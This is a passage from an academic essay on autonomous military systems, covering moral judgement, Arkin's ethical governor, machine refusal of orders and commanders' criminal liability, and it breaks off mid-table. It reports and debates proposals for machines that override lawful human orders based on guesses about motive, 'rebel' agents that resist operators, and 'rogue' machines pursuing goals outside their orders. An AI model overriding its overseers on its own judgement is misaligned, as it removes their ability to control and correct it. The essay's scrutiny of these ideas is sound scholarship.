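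Devitt gives machines less freedom than Hepworth and colleagues do. She assumes that a machine cannot depart from the actions its directive authorises, so the evacuation vehicle could have taken the detour only if someone had provided for a long detour without radio contact. Her approach makes the decision easier to trace to a person, but it is further from mission command. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster, and says that autonomous systems have to be agile too. A directive that lists permitted actions for every scenario could have the same weakness as that plan.

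### Consent to what nobody foresaw

Devitt reports that advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that much evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and conversations held months earlier rarely cover what happens. She warns armed forces to take this seriously. But she argues that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted in what they do, so planners may be able to cover a limited set of functions.

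The military case is also harder because no person can intervene when a control directive operates. The machine has to judge whether the directive fits the situation, whereas a patient's doctors and relatives can work out what she would have wanted when her directive doesn't fit.

The commander also cannot consent for everyone at risk. A patient accepts risks to her own body, but the commander signs for an unconscious soldier and any civilians along the route. Devitt points out that commanders take risks too, since they may face legal responsibility or lasting guilt. That is a reason for them to be careful, but the civilians still have no say. The signature is more useful as evidence of who authorised the machine, and on what information, than as consent. Devitt insists that the information matters because she thinks a commander who received only selected facts could not be morally responsible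 for the decision.

Commanders can still authorise responses to some events they have not foreseen by limiting effects instead of listing causes. A commander who permits a total delay of 15% has provided for a fallen tree, a flooded ford and a collapsed bridge without anticipating any of them. Limits on area, time and exposure to the enemy work in the same way.

These limits fail when they don't cover something important. Suppose the detour runs through a ravine where a family is hiding from the fighting, and the vehicle draws enemy fire onto them. The vehicle has stayed under cover, kept within the 15% limit and obeyed every other instruction, yet the commander would have forbidden the route if anyone had been able to ask.

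By Devitt's own standard, signing a directive does not make the commander morally responsible for deaths that nobody could have foreseen, so a responsibility gap could remain. A lieutenant driving the same route could have seen the family and turned back, even though his orders did not mention them.

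## The view that an officer's discretion requires moral judgement

To turn back at the ravine, the lieutenant would have to recognise the danger to the family as a reason to do so and weigh it against the life of the soldier he was carrying. Some philosophers think no machine can do this. In their view, a commander can give a machine options, such as a choice of three routes within a time limit, but not an officer's discretion, because discretion over people's lives requires moral judgement.

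Proponents of this view doubt that a machine can exercise weak discretion, which requires working out what an order's standard demands. They don't deny that it can choose between two equally good tracks.

### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published a well-known version of this view in 2015. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better sensors and software could not remove. John Danaher's *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) sets out one of their two arguments in three steps.

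1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to such a list.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The claim about lists draws on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles are part of moral judgement at all. Even Brad Hooker, who thinks that morality consists of rules, accepts that seeing whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination.

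Suppose a programmer tells the casualty vehicle to stay at least 200 metres from civilians. The rule would stop it from passing refugees on the only road to the hospital, even if they had moved aside to let it through. The rule would also let the vehicle draw fire onto a family 250 metres away. The programmer can add an exception for each case, but McDowell would expect new cases to keep requiring more exceptions.

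An army might reply that it doesn't need a perfect code. Officers misjudge situations too, and rules that rarely gave a bad answer could be good enough for carrying casualties along known roads. But an army that made this argument could no longer compare the system to an officer. It would be relying on the programmer to have anticipated most situations, and it gives officers discretion because nobody can do that.

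### Machines that learn from examples

Danaher mainly objects to the claim that machines need a complete list of principles. In machine learning, a programmer supplies many sample cases and a method for finding patterns in them, and the machine develops its own way of sorting new cases. Purves and his colleagues drew on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer following explicit instructions could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge. Engineers have since trained language models that can discuss unfamiliar moral problems although nobody gave them a full moral code, so the argument is now hard to defend in its original form.

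A machine that learns from examples could still lack moral judgement. People have to choose the examples and decide which answers are right, and they may disagree about whether saving two soldiers justified driving through the village. The machine may also learn to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, like the program that recognised wolves by the snow. If every forbidden target in its examples carried a red cross, it might learn to spare only targets with that emblem, and would then attack an unmarked cellar full of wounded men.

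Purves and his colleagues answer that their argument about morality and machines, if correct, applies to all future machines as well. Danaher thinks that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to be disproved. He is right that an uncertain theory of moral judgement is a weak basis for a permanent ban. But doubts about the theory do not show that any particular machine has good judgement. Its makers would have to show by testing that it responds well to cases unlike those it learned from.

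### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and his colleagues have a separate objection that would apply even to a machine whose decisions were as good as an officer's. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he joins the army and kills many of the invading soldiers, always within the laws of war. Something still seems wrong with his conduct, and an army that recruited such men as a policy would be doing something worse.

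They also imagine a sociopath who fights lawfully but is unmoved by the fact that his targets are people. A machine resembles the sociopath more than it resembles the racist. They argue that to act for a reason, an agent must have something like beliefs and desires, or must take a fact as counting in favour of the action. They think a machine has no such attitudes, so it cannot kill for the right reasons, or for any reason.

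Danaher tests this objection with hypothetical numbers. A soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the situation. A machine without moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions each, the soldier would make 150 more mistakes than the machine. It would be hard to justify those extra mistakes to the victims' families by pointing to the soldier's better reasons.

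Purves and his colleagues largely accept this. They think a machine's failure to act for the right reasons always counts against letting it make life-and-death decisions, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this. They concede that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be better than an ordinary one, although only the improved mine would be choosing whom to kill.

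Real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who are only likely to act for right ones. This answers the example of the racist well, but not the example of the sociopath, who troubles us because the right reasons are missing.

Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, proposes a different counterexample, in which two countries agree to settle a war by sending only machines into an area with no people. Nobody dies, and Madock thinks any theory that forbids this must be mistaken. But Purves and his colleagues object to machines that decide whether people live or die, and the machines in Madock's war make no such decisions.

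Acting for the right reasons matters more when an officer has discretion than in a single attack, because his reasons help to predict what he will do when his orders no longer cover the situation. A commander could watch the racist soldier for months and see nothing wrong, because the people he attacked out of hatred would also be lawful targets. If the commander then sent him to escort prisoners without witnesses, his hatred would give him a reason to harm them, which the law forbids. Reasons matter in this way for the unarmed vehicle as much as for a weapon.

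### The argument that lawful killing requires a human decision

Peter Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that law as well as morality requires human judgement. He finds this requirement implicit in three principles of the laws of war. Distinction requires attackers to separate combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Military necessity permits only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose. He concludes that armies may not let a machine initiate lethal force independently, a position that Kahn (2022) calls "Prohibitionism".

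Proportionality is Asaro's best evidence. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so somebody has to judge how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a given military advantage. Distinguishing civilians from combatants can also require interpretation. For example, a farmer with a rifle might be guarding sheep or acting as a lookout.

The laws assume that people will apply them, because only people could when states wrote them. This doesn't show when a person must decide, so Roorda could still reply that a commander can make these judgements before launch. Asaro's argument is stronger where the situation may change after launch. His argument does not cover the casualty vehicle, which uses no lethal force.

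Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that autonomous weapons wrong the enemy soldiers they attack, because soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other people, who can understand the value of the life they take. Human Rights Watch likewise objects that machines cannot understand or respect that value. This difference between people and machines is real, but it may not matter much to the target. A frightened conscript who fires blindly into a trench shows the men in it little respect, and they might prefer to face a machine that recognised a white flag.

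### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin defends machines by comparing them with real soldiers. He is convinced that machines can eventually behave better than people do in battle, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly.

Much of his evidence comes from a 2006 report by the U.S. Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen per cent thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as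 those with low levels.

Arkin argues that machines could avoid several causes of this behaviour. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target. It can combine information from many sensors quickly, and it needs no emotions such as fear or anger. He also hopes that it would not distort new information to fit prior expectations, a habit he thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Machines working alongside soldiers could report the soldiers' crimes, and might deter some of them just by being there.

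The survey shows how much room there is for improvement, but not that machines would do better than soldiers. A program could make the *Vincennes* mistake if it classified an aircraft early and gave too little weight to later readings. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* (Dakota Digital Academy), which supports Arkin, acknowledges that the comparison assumes adequate sensing. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues from similar hopes that states should keep developing these weapons and not ban them for now.

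Emotions also stop people from killing. Arkin cites an interview study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at the enemy, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since challenged these figures, but if many soldiers did hold back, some may have been reluctant to kill, and a machine would have no such reluctance. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that autonomous weapons can erode moral restraint among the people who use them, as killing becomes an authorised routine. An army could therefore commit fewer crimes of rage and still find it easier to carry out a cruel policy.

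### How the ethical governor checks an attack

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of the idea and tested it on a simulated drone. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. Before the governor can permit an attack, someone must have authorised lethal force, found a military necessity and accepted responsibility. The governor then applies four checks.

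1. It compares the drone's certainty about the target with a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It checks a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It checks whether an order or rule requires an attack on this kind of target, and blocks the attack if none does.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the least harmful way to destroy the target. If the expected damage to civilians and buildings is still too high for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

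In symbols, the governor permits an attack only if λ ≥ τ, every prohibition is false, at least one obligation is true, and d ≤ D(n). Here λ is the drone's certainty, τ is the threshold, d is the expected collateral damage, and D(n) is the most collateral damage the designers allow for a target of importance n, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason so that the operator or the planning software can look for an alternative.

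In one simulation the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. It chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The researchers had rated the convoy's importance as 2, which allowed a low level of collateral damage.

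People made most of the moral decisions in these examples before the governor ran. They decided how much certainty the drone needed, how important the convoy was and how much civilian harm attacking it could justify. Arkin and his colleagues also state as a major assumption that machines will be able to identify targets accurately despite the confusion of war, which is a large part of what distinction requires.

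The governor's output at the cemetery depended on a rule about landmarks, not on the mourners. The rule would not have applied if the soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field. A similar device would not have kept the casualty vehicle out of the ravine unless someone had listed drawing fire onto bystanders as a prohibition. A governor can still be valuable because it can block some unlawful attacks however the rest of the software works. But it limits a machine's choices without giving it an officer's ability to notice a consideration that nobody listed.

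### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

Refusal is a good test of this difference, because an officer must sometimes reject the commander's purpose as well as the plan. Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime under orders has a defence only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. American courts applied a similar standard to Lieutenant William Calley after the My Lai massacre of 1968, considering whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the order was unlawful.

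Countries set different thresholds for disobeying orders. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, contrast the United States, where soldiers may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, with Germany, where an order must also respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. A high threshold protects discipline in doubtful cases. For example, a gunner who suspects that his target is a school may not know that his commander has good evidence of a weapons store there.

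A programmer can make a machine refuse some manifestly unlawful orders by listing prisoners and hospitals as forbidden targets. Other orders are unlawful only in certain circumstances. An order to clear a road is routine, but it becomes unlawful if the road is full of refugees and the only quick way to clear it is to shoot. The legal standard depends on ordinary human sense, and a machine that lacks it may fail to recognize an unlawful order that would be obvious to any soldier.

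Grimal and Pollard want future machines to refuse more orders than soldiers are allowed to. They propose "robot rules of engagement", in which separate components would each check one aspect of an order. The machine would refuse even a lawful order if it found that the order reflected a human error or flaw, such as revenge or self-preservation. They compare this with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake.

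This goes too far. A commander under attack who calls for covering fire may want to save his own life and still be right to call for it. The machine would have to override a lawful order based on a guess about his motive. The anti-stall comparison also has a drawback. Grimal and Pollard mention in a note that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet, so a machine that overrides people to prevent mistakes also needs a safeguard against malfunction.

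### Machines that decline instructions

Researchers have built simpler kinds of refusal into robots. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, describe conditions a robot should check before it accepts an instruction. It must know how to do the task, be able to do it, and be able to do it now. The person must have the standing to give the instruction, and the action must not break a rule. In a demonstration, a small robot declined to walk off the edge of a table because it would be unsafe, but did so after the person promised to catch it.

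In *AI Rebel Agents*, Alexandra Coman and David Aha (2018) extend the idea to software that can reject goals or plans, or otherwise resist what other agents want from it. One reason to build such agents is that they may have information their operators lack. Reuth Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that machines working in teams with people are still too obedient. She proposes a scale of machine agency and considers what disobedience would involve at different levels.

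The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from the training of guide dogs. If a blind handler says "forward" while a car is approaching, the dog should stay put. The handler cannot see the danger and would have given a different command if he had known about it. The dog disobeys the instruction but serves the handler's purpose, which is to cross the street safely. Under mission command this would be disciplined initiative, and a machine could do something similar by stopping at a collapsed bridge.

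An officer who refuses to shoot prisoners does so for the sake of people outside the chain of command, not because the commander has the facts wrong. The commander can see the prisoners and wants them dead. More information should not change the officer's mind, and neither should the commander's promise to take the blame, even though the robot on the table was right to give way once someone promised to catch it.

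Refusals in civilian life can also protect someone other than the person giving the order. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a nurse whose chief physician orders medication for an unwilling patient. The nurse knows the patient can do without the drug and refuses out of respect for the patient's autonomy. The article raises the question of whether it would matter if the nurse were a robot. A robot could follow a rule against medicating unwilling patients, but to make the nurse's decision it would also have to judge when a patient needs a drug badly enough to be given it against their will.

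Armies could reasonably begin with machines that may refuse to use force but may never start using it on their own authority. A wrong refusal can also lead to deaths, but it usually leaves time for a person to reconsider. The people who program a fixed prohibition should also decide in advance who may lift it, and nobody should be allowed to lift the prohibition on killing prisoners. The casualty vehicle needs more flexible rules, since refusing to move can kill the soldier inside.

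### Whether discretion requires someone to blame

In Dworkin's example, a sergeant who has discretion over which men to choose can choose the wrong ones, and his lieutenant can reprimand him for it. If being open to blame is part of having discretion, a machine that nobody can blame has no discretion, even if it chooses well.

We give some freedom to those we can't fully blame. A parent may let a ten-year-old choose the way home from school, but the parent remains answerable and keeps the child's choices within narrow limits. An officer, by contrast, may have to decide which strangers to put in danger, and those strangers can reasonably expect whoever decided to answer for it.

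The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so they will need to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond appropriately. Robots that could do this might be easier to correct. But a father who wanted someone to recognise the wrong done to his child would not be satisfied unless the robot could also understand that wrong.

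If discretion requires someone who can be blamed, armies may still use machines that choose, but they should treat each choice they leave to a machine as an exercise of some person's discretion. In Arkin's simulation, that person is whoever decided how much civilian harm the convoy could justify. A commander could not defend a death by calling it the machine's judgement, although he might still escape blame if he could not have foreseen the death.

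Before a mission, then, the commander should leave the system only choices whose possible results someone is prepared to defend. A commander could defend letting the casualty vehicle choose between two empty tracks, but few would defend letting it decide whether to endanger a family to save a soldier. If the route might force that decision, an officer should be able to make it. Where the radio is unreliable, this may mean sending someone with the vehicle, which exposes another soldier to danger.

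## What a commander must know to be guilty in law

If the commander sends the machine out alone and it kills someone, prosecutors will want to know what he expected it to do. A criminal court normally needs proof of his state of mind, which an army does not need in order to remove him. Lawyers disagree about how much of the machine's deviation from the plan he must have foreseen.

They also disagree about what his crime would be. Some would charge him under command responsibility, for failing to control the machine as he should control a soldier. Others would charge him with committing the crime himself, with the machine as his instrument.

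### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

Command responsibility took its modern form at the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese commander in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. As White recounts in his Lieber Institute article, Yamashita had not personally ordered his troops' atrocities, but the tribunal convicted him for failing to control them, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the conviction stand. His lawyers had argued that American attacks left him unable to communicate with many of his units. The tribunal never made clear whether he was guilty because he knew about the crimes or because he should have known.

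Later courts tried to be more precise. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda could convict a commander who "had reason to know" of crimes, meaning that he had some information that put him on notice. Under the stricter test in Article 28 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), military commanders can be guilty if they "should have known". Suppose soldiers are killing villagers. A colonel who receives a letter of complaint from the village has reason to know. If his headquarters has no way of receiving complaints, he may have no information, but a court could still find that he should have known.

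Under Article 28, prosecutors have to prove five things.

1. The commander had effective control over the subordinates, and so could have prevented or punished their crimes.
2. The subordinates committed a crime, or were about to.
3. The commander knew this or, in the circumstances, should have known it.
4. The commander failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities.
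5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the subordinates properly.

Judges have not settled what several elements of command responsibility mean. In the ICC's case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, some judges would have asked whether the crimes would have happened but for his failure to control his troops properly. Others looked for a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes, and two saw no need for a causal link. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was to control troops in a foreign country from a distance.

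To compare these rules, suppose a captain orders an operator to launch an armed drone at a rocket launcher beside a farm track. The order lets the drone search four square kilometres for an hour and attack any launcher it finds there. The launcher has gone by the time the drone arrives. The drone searches the area without radio contact, mistakes a lorry full of irrigation pipes for another launcher and destroys it, killing two farmers. Nobody planned to attack the lorry. The most obvious charge would be the war crime of intentionally directing an attack against civilians.

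### Why a weapon may not count as a subordinate

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that Article 28 does not make the captain guilty of what the drone did, because control over a weapon is different in kind from control over a person. The trial judges in Bemba's case listed signs of effective control, such as the power to discipline soldiers, make sure they obey orders and withdraw them from the fighting. Officers can withdraw a drone or restrict where it flies, but they control all their weapons in this way, and nobody proposes to treat a howitzer as a subordinate.

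Spadaro concludes that command responsibility depends on a relationship that does not exist between a person and a machine. Threatening to punish a drone is useless, and so is training it as a commander trains soldiers, because such training relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality. A commander who learns of a soldier's crime must also have it punished or refer it to prosecutors, which a drone's commander cannot do.

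This part of her argument is open to question, because the duty in Article 28 is to "prevent or repress" crimes, and repressing them could include taking a faulty drone out of service. Her argument about the crime itself is harder to rebut. A superior is liable only if a subordinate committed a complete crime, including its mental element. A drone cannot intend to kill civilians, so it cannot commit the crime the captain would be liable for.

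The operator can form such an intention, and Spadaro accepts that he is the captain's subordinate. But the operator thought the drone would attack a launcher and did not intend to attack farmers. He therefore committed no war crime either, and the case against the captain under Article 28 fails. The more autonomous a weapon is, the harder it is to prove that its operator intended what it did, which also makes it harder to convict his superiors.

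But if both of them know about the fault and the operator launches the same drone over the same farms a week later, with the mental state the crime requires, the captain could be guilty of failing to stop him. Spadaro thinks a superior might have to ground the weapon until someone repairs it. She opposes extending the doctrine to cover the captain after the first strike, because she thinks it would punish people for being nominally in control, without real fault. She would rather have states keep a person in enough control of each weapon to be directly responsible for what it does.

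### Treating the machine as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) take the opposite view in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. They write about software that attacks computer networks and that its commander sometimes cannot contact. Stuxnet, a worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, operated inside a network with no connection to the internet, so nobody could send it new instructions.

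Buchan and Tsagourias think an autonomous weapon resembles a soldier because both make decisions within a system of command. The commander directs, limits, monitors and corrects them, though with a machine he does so by technical means. He is more likely to have effective control if the weapon has a narrow list of targets, a short time limit and a working off switch, and less likely if its network is closed or it acts faster than anyone can read its reports.

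They also distinguish between kinds of deviation. If the machine carries out an order in an unexpected way, or chooses a target of the type its commander described, it is still acting within his command. The attack on the lorry would probably qualify, because the drone was looking for launchers as instructed. But if a machine pursues a goal outside its orders, they regard it as "rogue", and its commander is not liable under Article 28.

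A commander could therefore be guilty under command responsibility when a machine changes its method, yet escape conviction when it replaces the purpose of her order, which is the most serious deviation under mission command. Buchan and Tsagourias say that no reasonable commander would deploy a weapon that she cannot control or has not tested. That is sound advice, but a commander who deployed a weapon she could not control could use her lack of control as a defence, since prosecutors must first prove effective control. Punishing her for deploying it would require another rule.

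Because a machine has no guilty mind, some scholars interpret "crime" in Article 28 of the Rome Statute to mean the wrongful act alone. They argue that a soldier's mental illness does not excuse a commander who lets that soldier kill civilians. Spadaro replies that soldiers have such an excuse only in exceptional cases, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind.

A human pilot could also have mistaken the pipes for rockets. An honest mistake is not the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, so neither the pilot nor the captain would be guilty of it. If the wrongful act alone were enough for guilt, the captain could be guilty when a drone made the same mistake. Such a rule may be justified, since engineers can look for a drone's errors in advance. But it would be a new rule, and the existing words of Article 28 probably do not support it.

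Buchan and Tsagourias are more persuasive about what commanders should have to find out. A commander could not excuse himself by saying the technology was too complicated. He would have to learn what the weapon can and cannot do, question its reports and follow up evidence of defects, including errors in training and credible press reports. A court could hold it against him if he failed to install an update that made the weapon better at recognising civilian targets. He could let updates install automatically, but only within limits that kept them from making the weapon less able to comply with the law. He would not be guilty if he assessed all the information reasonably but reached the wrong conclusion.

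### Treating the commander as the perpetrator

*The Combatant's Stance* (Ohlin, 2016) takes a different approach that avoids the question of whether a machine can be a subordinate. Under this approach, the captain would be guilty of committing the crime herself, through the drone. Criminal law already covers people who commit crimes through others, such as an adult who manipulates a child into killing someone.

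The German lawyer Claus Roxin extended this idea after Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, a chief organiser of the Holocaust. Roxin argued that a leader can commit crimes through an organisation that routinely carries out his orders and can replace any member who refuses. The leader controls whether the crime happens, even if others decide how. Ohlin thinks this theory suits a weapon that chooses its own targets, because it already allows the organisation a good deal of discretion. The ICC can also convict someone of committing a crime through another person whether or not that person is guilty, so Ohlin thinks judges would not need to decide whether the machine is a moral agent.

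The comparison works best for commanders who want the crime to happen. Eichmann's subordinates did what he wanted, whereas the captain wanted the drone to destroy a launcher. Ohlin himself doubts there is a clear difference between controlling whether a crime happens and controlling how. The captain allowed the drone to attack something within four square kilometres, but she did not decide that it would attack farmers.

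She would also need the mental state that the crime requires. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person knows about a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and ICC judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty. A reckless person, who knows only that there is a risk and goes ahead anyway, falls short of this. The Red Cross commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions counts recklessness as enough for wilfully attacking civilians, but ICC judges have held that it does not meet the normal requirement in Article 30. Lawyers still dispute whether it is enough for particular war crimes.

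Ohlin expects recklessness to be the usual problem with autonomous weapons. Most countries have a lesser offence, such as manslaughter, for people who kill recklessly. International criminal law has no equivalent, so a court would have to acquit a reckless commander or convict him of the same crime as someone who murders prisoners. Calling him an accomplice would not help, because an accomplice must assist a guilty perpetrator, and the machine isn't one. Ohlin suggests a new offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime, though he admits that the ICC's member states rarely make such changes.

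The same problem of labels arises under command responsibility. Like the Yugoslavia tribunal, Buchan and Tsagourias would convict the commander of neglecting his duty rather than of his subordinate's crime. That would describe a careless commander more fairly. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible for the crimes themselves, and according to Spadaro most scholars and judges accept this reading.

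### How the captain's knowledge changes the verdict

These approaches agree about a captain who was careful and about one who wanted the farmers dead, but disagree about one who was careless or took a known risk.

| What the captain knew | Spadaro | Buchan and Tsagourias | Ohlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had read thorough tests, which gave no sign that the drone mistook pipes for rockets | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
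| She had failed to read a warning about pipes | Not guilty, unless the operator committed a crime that she should have prevented | Could be guilty, because she should have known | Not guilty, because carelessness is not enough |
| She had read the warning, knew that farmers used the track and took the risk | Guilty only if the operator committed a crime that she failed to prevent, or the offence covers her own recklessness | Could be guilty | Guilty only if the offence covers recklessness |
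| She knew that the drone would hit the farmers' lorry and launched it for that reason | Guilty of committing the crime herself | Guilty of committing the crime herself | Guilty of committing the crime herself |

Where Buchan and Tsagourias say the commander could be guilty, prosecutors would also have to prove effective control, a failure to take reasonable measures and perhaps causation. Spadaro's answer for the careless captain fits current law best, even though it lets someone who was at fault escape an international conviction. National law can deal with some of these cases. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence, and that charge fits a failure to read a safety warning much better than a charge of attacking civilians would.

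### A hundred missions with a 1% risk

Commanders rarely get a warning as specific as the one about pipes. They are more likely to know how often the drone fails. Suppose the captain plans 100 missions, each with an independent 1% chance of a harmful deviation. The expected number of deviations is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The chance of having none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The chance of two or more is about 26%.

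The captain can therefore believe that at least one mission will probably go wrong, even though she has good reason to think each one has a 99% chance of avoiding a harmful deviation. If the drone destroys the farmers' lorry on mission 42, she will not have known beforehand that it would.

A prosecutor might argue that she really decided to approve the whole series. A 63% chance falls short of virtual certainty, but with 500 missions the chance of at least one harmful deviation would be over 99%, and she could be virtually certain that the drone would eventually do harm. If this counted as knowledge, though, a general who approved all 500 missions could be guilty when five captains who approved 100 each were not, although every mission carried the same risk. The head of a large ambulance service can likewise be sure that one of its drivers will eventually hit a pedestrian, and nobody would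 say that he knowingly caused that particular accident.

Recklessness is a better description of what the captain did, but only if the risk was unreasonable. The Red Cross commentary describes a reckless person as someone who accepts the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Taken literally, this would include almost every officer who has fired artillery near a town. A court would need to consider what the captain hoped to gain and whether she had a safer way to achieve it. A 1% risk to farmers may be reasonable if the launcher is about to fire on a city, but unreasonable if the drone is hunting an empty supply truck. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related argument that critics misread the law against attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks when they treat unreliable weapons as violating it.

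If the commander never asked how often the drone fails, she was negligent. That might satisfy the "should have known" part of Article 28, but even if machines can commit crimes, prosecutors would still have to show that the drone was about to commit one. It would be odd to say that of a drone with a 99% chance of completing its mission harmlessly, so they would need evidence of a more specific danger than the average failure rate.

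An average error rate can also hide such a danger. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises arguments that treat reliability as a simple measure. Suppose the drone makes a harmful error on one in five missions over farmland and never makes one elsewhere. If five of the 100 missions cross farmland, the average is still 1%. But a captain who knows the pattern and sends the drone over farmland takes a 20% risk each time, which she could avoid by choosing another weapon there. If she did not know the pattern, the court should ask whether anyone had test results that showed it, and whether she could have seen them.

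The commander should also revise her estimate of the failure rate as the missions go on. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of two or more harmful deviations in the first ten missions would be only about 0.4%. After two in ten, she should suspect that the tests were wrong or that conditions have changed, and stop flying until someone finds the cause. After a third, she would find it much harder to say that she could not have known.

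### The Brereton Report and soldiers who hid their crimes

Paul Brereton, an Australian judge and army reserve general, had to decide what commanders should have known about their human subordinates. His team interviewed 423 witnesses for the *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) of the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF). The findings included allegations of 39 unlawful killings by or involving Australian personnel, none in the heat of battle.

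Brereton found no evidence that commanders knew of the crimes or were recklessly indifferent to them. He also found that they had not failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect the crimes, and gave two main reasons in a paragraph that White quotes. One was that few people would have imagined that elite soldiers could behave this way, so commanders had little cause for suspicion. The other was mission command, which he thought applied especially to special forces because they give patrol commanders much independence.

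White rejects this use of mission command and compares it with Yamashita's defence. Commanders who practise mission command properly have to know their subordinates well enough to judge how much freedom each can handle, so in his view it was a reason they should have known about the killings. If their systems for detecting crime fail, he says, "the failure belongs to the commander". Mick Ryan, writing for the Lowy Institute, similarly criticises leaders for failing to know about the crimes, ask about them, report them or prevent more.

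Brereton's reasoning is stronger on criminal guilt than White allows. He did not rely on mission command alone, and he warned against using hindsight to judge what commanders should have done. A commander can have sensible systems for reporting crimes and still learn nothing if a patrol agrees to lie. An army can reasonably hold a commander responsible for every failure of these systems when it decides who should keep a command, but a criminal law that did the same would convict people who had done nothing wrong. Australia's Criminal Code also requires a commander to have known or been reckless, whereas the Rome Statute accepts "should have known". This may explain why Brereton looked for reckless indifference.

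White is right that a commander cannot show he did enough by citing mission command. Mission command can explain why he was not present, but an inquiry still has to decide what checks he should have made on subordinates with so much freedom.

Brereton found that troop, squadron and task group commanders bore "moral command responsibility and accountability" for what happened under them, despite their lack of criminal guilt, according to The Nightly's *Government panned for stripping medals from up to 10 Afghanistan vets*. He recommended a review of their decorations, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, relied on this in deciding about their medals (The New Daily, 2024). Brereton did not extend this responsibility to the most senior leaders. He thought higher commanders in the Middle East were not in a position to influence or control special forces operations. Strategic Analysis Australia's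 *Afghanistan war crimes debacle exposes Defence leadership vacuum* cites this finding and notes that apparently no one above lieutenant colonel was sanctioned.

Brereton's reasons would help the drone's captain much less. She could hardly say a harmful error was unimaginable if the drone's makers had told her to expect one in every 100 missions. She also would not be misled by soldiers lying to protect their comrades, although the drone's records may be incomplete or unreadable. An officer might trust a patrol commander because he has known him for years, but the captain has only test results and her own experience of the drone. A court could reasonably expect her to check on it more closely than Brereton expected officers to check on elite soldiers.

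### Records and tests that would let a court decide

Even a clear legal standard would be of little use if nobody could establish what the captain knew before the launch. Most of the evidence would have to come from records made before the deaths, because people remember warnings differently once they know what happened.

| What the court has to decide | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
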